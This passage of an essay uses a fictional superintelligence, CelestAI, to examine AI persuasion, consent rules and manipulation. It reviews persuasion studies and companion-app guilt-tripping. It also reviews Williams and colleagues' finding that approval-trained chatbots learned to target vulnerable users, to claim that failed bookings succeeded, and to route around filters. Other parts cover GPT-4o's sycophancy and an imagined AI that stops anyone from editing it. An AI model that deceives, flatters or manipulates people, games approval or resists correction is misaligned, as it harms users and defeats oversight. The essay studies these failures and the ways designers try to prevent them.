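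*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some early studies found the models at least as persuasive as human writers while others found them less persuasive, and that differences in setting explained much of the disagreement. Later studies are larger and use stronger opponents.

### Debate champions and paid canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems against people who persuade competitively or professionally. In three of the four experiments, paid online participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. They weren't told whether they were chatting with a person or an AI, and the chats typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated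 to politics.

The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI systems beat them by another 4.6 points. Professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, raised agreement by 6.9 points, and the AI systems beat them by another 5.9. The researchers found nobody among the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments who reliably did better than the AI average.

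The AI seems to have won by writing more. It replied with about 294 words in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. Forty-three debaters came back for eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, and still lost by 4.1 points. They drew level only with an AI limited to human speed and message length.

In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

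These effects had mostly faded when the researchers asked people about the policies again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. Fading is a serious problem for a political campaign that talks to voters in spring and needs their votes in autumn, but CelestAI can upload someone as soon as he agrees, so he only has to stay persuaded until then.

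### How many people change their answer

A rise of 13 points on a 100-point scale could come from everyone moving a little, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. Hackenburg and colleagues also counted those who did. Of the people who opposed a proposal at the start, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the kind of human persuader. Some of the 48 percent would probably have switched when asked a second time even without talking to an AI.

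*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that paid people for correct answers to a quiz with two options per question. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who was paid for succeeding. The persuader argued for the right answer on about half the questions and the wrong one on the rest. People working alone got 70 percent of answers right. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, this fell to 55 percent, so on an average question Claude moved 15 people in a hundred from right to wrong, compared with 8 for the paid humans. About 45 people in a hundred gave the wrong answer that Claude recommended, but 30 of them would have given it anyway.

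Shoppers were easier to persuade. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly chose a random fifth of the e-books in a real catalogue to promote, then let about 2,000 keen readers pick a book from it. The share who picked a promoted book was 22 percent with an ordinary search page that put those books near the top, and 61 percent with a chatbot instructed to steer people towards them.

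Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro, made by their employer Google DeepMind, on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model argued about public policy or promoted one of two invented investment funds or health supplements. The comparison group read cards that also favoured one side, so the difference between the groups measures the effect of the conversation beyond that of one-sided text. The table gives results for a version of the model that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone.

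| Study | What the AI promoted | Comparison | People per hundred who chose it in the comparison group | People per hundred who chose it after talking to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The wrong quiz answer | Working alone | 30 | 45 |
| Liu and colleagues | The right quiz answer | Working alone | 70 | 82 |
| Salvi and colleagues | Randomly chosen books | Search page | 22 | 61 |
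| Akbulut and colleagues | A fund the person had not favoured | Cards | 35 | 62 |
| Akbulut and colleagues | A policy position the person had not held | Cards | 31 | 46 |
| Akbulut and colleagues | A supplement the person had not favoured | Cards | 46 | 41 |

In the earlier example, CelestAI gets consent from 98 of every 100 people whom uploading would harm. No system in these experiments comes near that. The largest gap is for the books, where most people probably had no strong reason to prefer one title to another. The supplement results show that a conversation with an AI can be no more persuasive than a set of cards.

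The quiz also allows a rough check on the claim that agreement with a good enough persuader reveals nothing. When Claude argued for the right answer, 82 percent of people gave it, and when it argued for a wrong answer, 45 percent gave that, a ratio of about 1.8. The ratio was about 2.1 for the human persuaders and 1.01 for CelestAI. When someone agreed with Claude, the answer was right about 65 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for agreement with a human. Agreement with the more persuasive speaker was slightly less informative, which is consistent with the claim, but it was still some evidence that the answer was right.

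### What tailoring adds

CelestAI offers David a girlfriend and Lars money, and she would probably do much worse with one speech for everyone. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi et al., 2024) found some early support for this. In the study, 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more afterwards were 82 percent higher than in debates between humans. If 50 people in a hundred would have moved towards a human debater, about 64 would have moved towards GPT-4. Without the information, the odds were only 21 percent higher than in debates between humans, a difference that could easily have been chance. There were only about 150 debates in each condition, so part of the gap between the two GPT-4 results could also have been chance.

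A far larger study found that personal information made very little difference. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. They personalised the arguments in three ways: telling the model what the person thought about the issue and why, training a model on people's views and details such as age and party, and using those details to choose the most promising of several replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one.

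Telling a model to fill its argument with facts and evidence did much more, adding 2.3 points compared with an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that rely on understanding the listener, such as reframing an argument around that person's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction.

A smaller study, *Tailored Truths* (2025), found that a personalised AI debater changed opinions by 0.48 of a step on an agreement scale, compared with 0.78 for a plain one. A debater that combined personal details with statistics did better than either, but the estimates were imprecise.

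These results count against tailoring arguments to a short profile of the listener. Any conversation also involves some tailoring, because the speaker can answer the objection a listener has just raised. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a fixed 200-word message. CelestAI also knows far more than a short profile could hold, since she may have watched a player every evening for a year.

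Making more claims may also substitute for tailoring them to the listener. Across the debaters, canvassers and AI systems, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted very well how far opinions moved. An unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a given listener finds convincing, though they can't tell from their data whether this happened. If it did, today's systems don't need to know which argument will work because they can use so many, whereas CelestAI can predict the right one and use only that.

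None of these experiments tested her other kind of tailoring, changing the offer itself. An AI that can only argue for a fixed policy can't invent a companion like Butterscotch. The closest real products are companion apps, which offer users an AI friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, examined what such apps do when a user tries to leave. The researchers had a language model chat with companions on six apps and then say goodbye, and they collected 200 replies from each app. They sorted the manipulative replies into six types. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon or implied that being left would hurt them. Others pressed the user with questions or carried on as if nobody had said goodbye. In experiments with human volunteers, such replies kept people chatting after they had meant to stop, more from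 curiosity or anger than enjoyment.

The apps are crude compared with CelestAI, who tells Síofra to go to bed. She can give up another ten minutes of Síofra's time because she wants much more from her than that.

### Truth, volume and manipulation

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The AI argued from evidence, so the result suggested that persuasive AI might lead people towards the truth.

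A follow-up, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), found that AI could also talk people into conspiracy theories, and that people weren't inherently harder to mislead than to inform. Correcting people afterwards reversed the effect, and telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. One newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the original work to theories that are still taking shape.

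A rule requiring accuracy hampers someone arguing for a conspiracy theory because so little true evidence supports it. The rule would hamper CelestAI much less, since plenty of true evidence favours a life without illness.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims that AI systems made in political arguments during their 2025 experiments. They rated 81 percent of the claims accurate, but the more persuasive systems tended to be less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time when told to rely on facts and evidence, and 78 percent of the time under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 percent.

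The falsehoods probably weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. A system that produces as many claims as it can may run out of true ones. But listeners' own judgment hardly protected them in the 2026 experiments. Whether they thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

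Manipulative tactics did not consistently make Gemini more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues tested one version that was given only a goal and another that was also explicitly told to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In the policy conversations, 9 percent of the first version's replies contained at least one such tactic, compared with 30 percent of the second's. The two versions were about equally good at changing people's minds on policy and getting them to switch funds, but the manipulative version did better with supplements, where it got 55 percent of people to switch.

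Policy conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to succeed. This doesn't prove that those appeals backfired, because the model may have used them when a listener was already resisting. Another AI identified the tactics, and it agreed with human judges on only 57 percent of a set of deliberately difficult cases.

If the pattern holds, a rule against manipulation might make more agreements valid without reducing the number of people who agree by very much.

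Disclosure didn't significantly reduce the share of book buyers who chose a sponsored book either. Salvi and colleagues warned people that the chatbot would promote certain books and labelled those books as sponsored, and 55 percent still chose one. When they told the chatbot to hide what it was doing, it persuaded fewer people, 41 percent, but only 15 percent of its users reported noticing any bias.

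Afterwards, people could swap their book for a dollar. People the chatbot had steered kept their books about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books they had been promoting, only about five more people in a hundred took the money. The promoted books had been chosen at random, yet most people who had wanted to keep theirs were still content with them. This fits the suspicion that approval after the fact is easy to get, at least when the choice matters this little.

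### What a fourteen-minute chat can't show

We can't tell whether people could resist a superintelligence like CelestAI from the fact that half of them resist Claude, or by extending the trend in persuasiveness upwards. In the 2025 experiments, a model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive, which by itself would make progress slow. But two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because of how OpenAI had trained them later. Some theories of communication also hold that there are limits to how far anyone can be persuaded, but nobody knows where those limits are, or whether a better persuader could get round them by changing people's circumstances instead of arguing.

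The experiments also provide little evidence about persistence, one of CelestAI's main advantages. In the quiz, Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about a point of that lead with each question. After people confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong answers, they followed its advice 61 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent otherwise. Human persuaders lost almost no influence when this happened to them. An AI that people catch misleading them may therefore gain little by asking again. CelestAI seems to understand this, since she avoids lies that could make people distrust her.

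Opinions may also be a poor guide to actions, which are all CelestAI needs from people. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that talking to an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by almost 20 percentage points. But in experiments with 14,779 people, they found no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most.

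Agreeing to upload is a far greater sacrifice than signing a petition. The most anyone gave up in these experiments was a few pounds, and someone who would give 40 pence to charity to end an awkward conversation might not give up his body. But low stakes can also make people careless, and someone who would resist a sales pitch for a book might listen closely to an offer to cure his cancer. It isn't obvious whether the experiments overestimate or underestimate how easily people could be persuaded to upload.

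Everyone in the experiments had also agreed to take part and was paid to chat. The people most likely to walk away from CelestAI, such as Greg, are probably the least likely to sign up to be persuaded by an AI.

A more informative experiment would last for months and involve a choice with a real cost. Researchers could offer 2,000 people a savings account that locks up £500 for a year. As in the test imagined earlier for CelestAI, an independent interviewer would first record who wants the account and whom it would suit. AI systems of different strengths would then argue for the account as often as each person allowed. One group would also hear from a second AI that argued against it. A year later, the interviewer would ask everyone whether they were glad they agreed. Ethically, the researchers would have to let people withdraw early and repay anyone who lost money, which would make the choice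 less like uploading.

Researchers should also invite people who have already said they don't want to be persuaded, and record how many refuse to start. Among those who do listen, they could compare how often each AI persuades people the account would suit and people it would not suit. If the ratio between the two rates fell towards 1 as the systems got stronger, a yes would become weaker evidence that the account suits the person, even if most people still said no.

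## Writing a consent rule for a real AI system

A bank that used an AI to sell that savings account would presumably forbid it to open one for anyone who hadn't said yes. This rule would have the same weakness as CelestAI's consent rule, because it would require a yes without limiting what the AI could do to get one.

### How a yes becomes a target

Suppose the AI scores V for every account it opens and can choose between several methods of getting a customer to agree. If method m works with probability p(m) and costs c(m) in time and effort, an AI that maximises its expected score will pick the method with the highest value of

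p(m)V − c(m).

Without the rule, the AI would open an account for every customer and collect V each time. The rule requires it to get a yes first, so a yes is now worth V to it. What the customer understands, or wanted last week, affects the AI's choice only by making some methods of getting a yes easier or more likely to work.

Suppose Joan has saved £500 for a new boiler and would be foolish to lock it up for a year. A bank's AI will spend up to 50 minutes getting her to put it in a one-year account. Every method works on her eventually, and the bank's designers can think of four: threatening her, lying to her, changing her circumstances and arguing fairly. Threatening her is the quickest, at one minute, so the AI does that. The designers ban whatever they catch it doing, and each time it moves to the quickest method left.

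| What the designers have just banned | What the AI does next | Minutes it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Threatens to close Joan's current account | 1 |
| Threats | Tells her, falsely, that the offer ends tonight | 2 |
| False statements | Tells her, truly, that thousands of people joined this week, but not that most of them want to leave | 3 |
| Misleading statements | Raises the fees on her current account | 10 |
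| Changing her other options | Asks her on the day she comes home from hospital | 15 |
| Asking when she is tired or ill | Leaves her alone | 0 |

Joan says yes in each of the first five rows. If the designers had banned only the three bad methods they first thought of, the AI would still be misleading her with true statements.

A fair argument would work on Joan too, but it would take 200 minutes because the account is wrong for her. It might take 20 for a customer whom the account suits. Once fair argument is the only method left, the AI wins over that customer and doesn't try to persuade Joan, so a yes is again good evidence that the account suits the customer. The bans can protect Joan even though the AI doesn't care about her, as long as they leave no way to win her over in less than 50 minutes.

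The bans wouldn't protect Joan from CelestAI, who stands to gain an emigrant's whole future, perhaps billions of years of satisfied values. For that much gain, even a 200-day argument would be worthwhile. The bans would change how CelestAI persuaded Joan, but persuading her would still be worth the effort.

### The nearest method nobody has banned

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the AI's next move the nearest unblocked strategy. In an article of that name for the online encyclopedia Arbital, he imagines an AI built to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it gets cleverer, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers forbid heroin, so it turns to cocaine, and when they forbid the other known drugs, it starts inventing a new one. When they forbid it to drug people by force, it plans to build a machine to do it, and then to pay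 humans instead. Once they have forbidden all involuntary drugging, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily.

The programmers in this story require consent to protect people, but the requirement leaves a loophole because the AI can get people to consent, as CelestAI does. When the programmers then forbid it to persuade people to take drugs, it goes back to the garbage. Eventually it becomes clever enough to stop anyone from editing it, and it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

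Yudkowsky expects this pattern only under three conditions. First, the AI must be searching for whatever achieves its goal, so that when the designers block one route, it still tends towards similar ones. Second, the setting must be too complicated for the designers to list all those routes. If they forbid the centre square in tic-tac-toe, they can be certain that no other square is almost the centre, but they can't be that certain about ways of influencing Joan. Even a designer who worked through the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples of manipulation, from charm to guilt, would miss some. Third, the designers must be unable to define exactly what they want, whereas a chess programmer can define checkmate.

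He suggests listing what the AI may do instead of what it may not. The bank could allow its AI only to send every customer the same leaflet once. That would be much safer, but a bank doesn't need an expensive AI to send leaflets. If it also let the AI answer questions, which is the main reason to have one, the AI would again be choosing among countless things to say.

In the comments under the article, Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, objects that sensible people won't build an AI to maximise something and then patch it with penalties, because such a design looks doomed for many other reasons. He is probably right, but Hanna was in a hurry and built something close to it. Companies train today's chatbots rather than writing them a list of goals and penalties. As part of this training, people or other AI systems rate a model's answers, and the company adjusts the model to earn better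 ratings. But a good rating is also a kind of consent, and researchers have found that a model can learn to get one by bad means.

### Training a chatbot on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further on thumbs up or thumbs down ratings from users. Other language models simulated the users. After each round of conversations, the researchers adjusted the model towards answers that users liked and away from those they disliked, then repeated the process with the new version.

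They set up four kinds of conversation. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again. In the second, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed and only the chatbot could see the error. In the third, users asked for advice about trying something risky for the first time. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

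Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapist encouraged drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted encouragement. When a booking failed, the booking assistant told people that it had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip so that the failure wouldn't matter. The adviser stopped mentioning the drawbacks of risky choices, and users made those choices more often.

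At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues accepted that this was unrealistic for therapy, where many people value hard truths, so they made only 2 percent of users easy to exploit. The model learned to identify these users from their backgrounds and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

A simple example shows why training would produce this. Suppose 98 out of 100 users give a thumbs up only to sound advice, and the other two only to encouragement. A model that always gives sound advice gets 98 thumbs up, and one that always encourages people gets two. To get all 100, a model has to work out which kind of user it is talking to.

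One of the two remedies the researchers tried was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. The therapist stayed nearly as harmful even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data. But they improved its scores on safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

They also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked reliably. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead, which the filter was less likely to flag. This is a nearest unblocked strategy, and it emerged in training even though nobody designed the model to look for loopholes.

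Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the damage. A model that misbehaved with only 2 percent of users scored no differently from the original. In some tests, the researchers let a trained model reason privately before it answered. Its reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes included plans to deceive that user. This reasoning may not show what produced the advice, but it might well reassure a person who read it.

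The study's main weakness is that none of the users were real. The researchers also described the exploitable users as gullible or dependent, but they report that the result held when they removed this hint. Larger models from another family, Google's Gemma 2, learned harmful behaviour too. The longest conversations the researchers tried had about ten steps, at which point their training method became unstable. They therefore couldn't test the slow, patient influence that CelestAI uses.

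### A chatbot that flattered everyone

A few months later, OpenAI ran into a milder version of the problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the updated model praised terrible ideas. OpenAI later said the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

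In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the formal evaluations looked good, the users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it went ahead with the release, which it now accepts was the wrong decision.

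GPT-4o seems to have flattered nearly everybody, which is why so many people noticed so quickly. The episode doesn't show that it picked out vulnerable people, as the model in the experiment did. An update that flattered only one user in fifty might have stayed in use much longer.

OpenAI has been adjusting how its models talk to people ever since. Its *Model Release Notes* describe new guidance from October 2025 against language that could isolate people or make them emotionally dependent on a chatbot, and a March 2026 update to cut teasers such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite protests from users who had grown attached to it. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI changed GPT-6 on 29 October 2026 to make it less flattering for ChatGPT users on the free plan or the cheap Go plan.

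The protesters sincerely wanted to keep GPT-4o, and some of them had probably benefited from it. But a model trained on approval will tend to please the people it talks to, so the protesters' attachment is weak evidence that it was good for them. Lars's gratitude is weak evidence for the same reason.

### Removing the reason to influence people

The bank could try to make sure that its AI gains nothing by changing Joan's mind. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a way to do this for "delicate state", which means any part of the world that is hard to write a goal for and easy to damage on purpose, such as a person's political beliefs or preferences. The method scores an action by its effects on the goal, leaving out any effect that passes through the delicate state, so designers don't have to decide which beliefs people ought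 to have.

For the bank, the delicate part is Joan's willingness to open the account. Suppose an account is worth 100 points, and 30 percent of people like Joan would agree after reading a plain leaflet, while 90 percent would agree under pressure. An ordinary AI's expected score is 90 points if it uses pressure and 30 if it uses the leaflet. Under the new scoring, the designers treat the leaflet as the default and calculate every score as if Joan were as willing as she would be after reading it. Pressure now has an expected score of 30 points too, so the AI gains nothing by using it instead of the leaflet. It can still raise its score in other ways, such as making each account cheaper to run.

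The AI also has no reason to avoid pressure. If sending the leaflet loses the AI 2 points and sending a pressuring message loses it 1, pressure scores 29 and the leaflet 28, so the AI pressures Joan. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained this way can still affect the delicate part as a side effect. They therefore also need that part to be stable, meaning actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box, which comes apart if you press in the right places but survives being used as a mallet.

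People's beliefs may be stable in this sense when a chatbot is one influence among many, but Lars's circumstances keep changing because CelestAI is uploading everyone around him. She would still empty his city even if she were not seeking his consent and uploaded only people who asked.

The designers also have to work out what Joan would have thought after reading only the leaflet. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone can't reveal this kind of effect, except over a single step, so the designers need a good model of Joan, and in Iceman's story only CelestAI has good models of people.

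A simpler arrangement would be to have one AI explain the account and to score that AI the same whether or not Joan agrees, so that it has no stake in her answer. The bank would still have a stake. If it tried several versions of the AI and kept whichever opened the most accounts, it would be selecting for persuasion without having told any of them to persuade. GPT-4o similarly came to flatter people without OpenAI intending it.

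### Which version of a person to satisfy

CelestAI's goal is to satisfy people's values, and those can change too, sometimes because of her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies AI systems that can change the standard people judge them by. In a standard mathematical model of decisions, a fixed reward function scores every action. The paper extends this model by making the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can alter.

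In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first one and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so he scores each later one +100. If the AI adds up Bob's reactions as they happen, the total is zero after two theories and positive after three. The better the AI is at planning ahead, the more reason it has to accept Bob's first reaction. Lars's later reactions could outweigh his terrible month in the same way.

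Having a system consider only immediate results doesn't solve this, because some kinds of influence work immediately. A misleading headline gets a click today, and only a system that considers later results can account for the reader losing trust in the site.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count, and find that each one either risks bad influence or is too cautious to be much use. The table shows how each applies to Lars.

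| Whose judgement counts | What could go wrong with Lars |
|---|---|
| Lars's at each moment | A month of misery is worth it if she can make him happy for centuries afterwards |
| Lars's at the end, looking back | She can make him approve of anything |
| Lars's at the start | She holds him to his old tastes even if he has good reason to change them |
| Lars's as it would have developed without her | She can't help him do better than that, and may still push him in other directions |
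| Lars's at each moment, provided his tastes develop as they would have without her | There may be almost nothing she is allowed to do |
| Lars's now, ignoring everything later | She can't plan ahead for him, but quick tricks still pay |
| That of one version of Lars chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose that version |
| Every version of Lars, each of which must prefer the result to her doing nothing | The old Lars vetoes the edit |

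Using Lars's judgement at the start is less safe than it sounds, as the paper shows with an example adapted from Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. Once he is one, he hates it. An AI loyal to the original Derek would coax him into poetry and keep him there, ignoring the complaints of the later Derek, who has to live that life.

The fourth row shows how Carroll and colleagues classify Farquhar's method. Like Frankfurt's test for coercion, the method needs a baseline of what would have happened without the AI, and in both cases it is unclear when to remove CelestAI. If she vanishes at the end of Lars's month in Equestria, he has no body and nothing to run on.

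Carroll and colleagues also show that we can't determine from the mathematics which influence is acceptable. If we kept Bob's numbers but replaced the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that he dreads and then loves, many people would be glad someone had talked him into them.

### Judging how a change came about

Whoever writes a consent rule has to say what makes the piano lessons different. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* (2023), Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should not change people's values illegitimately or prevent legitimate changes. For her, legitimacy depends on how a change happens, not on whether the new values are better. She looks at how far people direct the process themselves and whether they can slow, redirect or stop it.

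Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley watches whatever videos a website recommends, and many turn out to be about jazz. Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's isn't. She thinks Finley's is in between. Nobody forced him to watch, but he never set out to like jazz, and the website was mostly designed to keep him watching.

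Síofra's evenings on her PonyPad are a lot like Finley's. She could stop playing at any time. But nobody can stop or redirect an upload once the machine has destroyed the body, so uploading does badly on the second part of the test, even for someone who spent years deciding. Most surgery does badly on it too. A sensible version of the test would ask whether people could turn back at every stage before the irreversible one, and would set a higher standard for the earlier stages when the last one is permanent.

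Ammann accepts that her standard would rule out some changes most people would welcome, such as making everyone in the world peaceful at the press of a button, but she thinks the alternative is riskier. She doesn't claim a complete account of legitimacy, and an engineer would need one, or at least something to measure. If the engineer measured whether people felt in control, the system would have an incentive to produce that feeling even in people who weren't in control.

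### What current rules would forbid

Companies mostly use ordinary language, rather than a formula, to tell their models how to behave. *Claude's Constitution* describes the character and values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate every situation, but it keeps a few absolute prohibitions where mistakes would be especially harmful. It also distinguishes being helpful from merely pleasing the user.

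The document tells Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. It rules out exploiting people's psychological weaknesses and creating false impressions, including by selective emphasis. It also treats influencing someone in a way Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling them about as a warning sign.

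This is a reasonable answer to the nearest unblocked strategy problem. A model that understands why it shouldn't mislead Joan doesn't need a separate rule against calling her when she has just left hospital. But it works only if training really gives the model that judgement. The model that Williams and colleagues trained could also describe its advice in terms of the user's wellbeing.

In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. Versions from that year also told the model not to steer users towards its own agenda through psychological manipulation or by leaving out relevant facts. OpenAI published a reorganised version on 29 October 2026. Releasebot's copy of the announcement lists five values, including honesty and human agency, and mentions new guidance on memory and personalisation,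 both of which a model would need to tailor its approach to one person.

In the European Union, manipulation by AI can also be illegal. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies even if nobody intended the distortion, but the technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

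The table matches CelestAI's methods with the rule that seems to fit each one best.

| Method | Closest current rule | What CelestAI could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired judgment | The EU ban on manipulative techniques | Argue that uploading harms nobody |
| Selective truth | Anthropic's rule against misleading emphasis | Leave out whatever she judges irrelevant, such as her plans for other galaxies |
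| Made-to-order companionship | OpenAI's guidance on emotional reliance | Have Butterscotch encourage David to see his friends, and wait |
| Changed circumstances | OpenAI's guidance that models should limit side effects and prefer reversible actions | Let other people's decisions empty the world |
| Patience | None that clearly applies | Ask again tomorrow |
| Tailored argument | Anthropic allows it if it is accurate and relevant | Use the true argument that she knows will work |

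Most of what she does to Lars and Red Pearl would break at least one of these rules. The table also shows that the rules are weakest where she does least to the individual listener, because companies wrote them mainly for a chatbot talking to a user. Such a chatbot doesn't normally control public services in the user's city, such as whether it still has a hospital.

The EU ban would be hard to apply to CelestAI for two other reasons. A court would have to decide whether uploading is a significant harm, which means deciding whether Lars survived it. It would also have to decide what Lars would otherwise have done. If the court assumed that without the drink CelestAI would have tried another method, rather than left him alone, she could defend almost anything by pointing to all the other methods she had.

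### Limits on how persuasive a system may become

A company could also decide that a system is too persuasive to release without extra protection, regardless of how it intends the system to behave. Google DeepMind added such a threshold to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company judged that Gemini 3 Pro, the model that Akbulut and colleagues tested, was below the threshold.

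The threshold depends on harm as well as persuasive power. If CelestAI's developers believed that Equestria was good for people, they could conclude that she was below the threshold, even though she could talk nearly all of humanity into leaving their bodies.

OpenAI once had a risk threshold that she would have crossed. Its *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023 tracked persuasion alongside risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It rated a model's persuasion "critical", the highest level, if the model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. OpenAI said it would stop developing any model that remained at that level after safety measures.

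In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks. It said it would deal with persuasion through the *Model Spec*, by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse. These measures may suit present systems, which still fail to persuade many people, but they are less suited to a system that could persuade almost anyone. Restrictions on customers don't cover what the model does for its own purposes, and the *Model Spec* protects people only if the model follows it. The old threshold didn't depend on the model behaving well, because OpenAI could have measured how many people the model persuaded, and then stopped.
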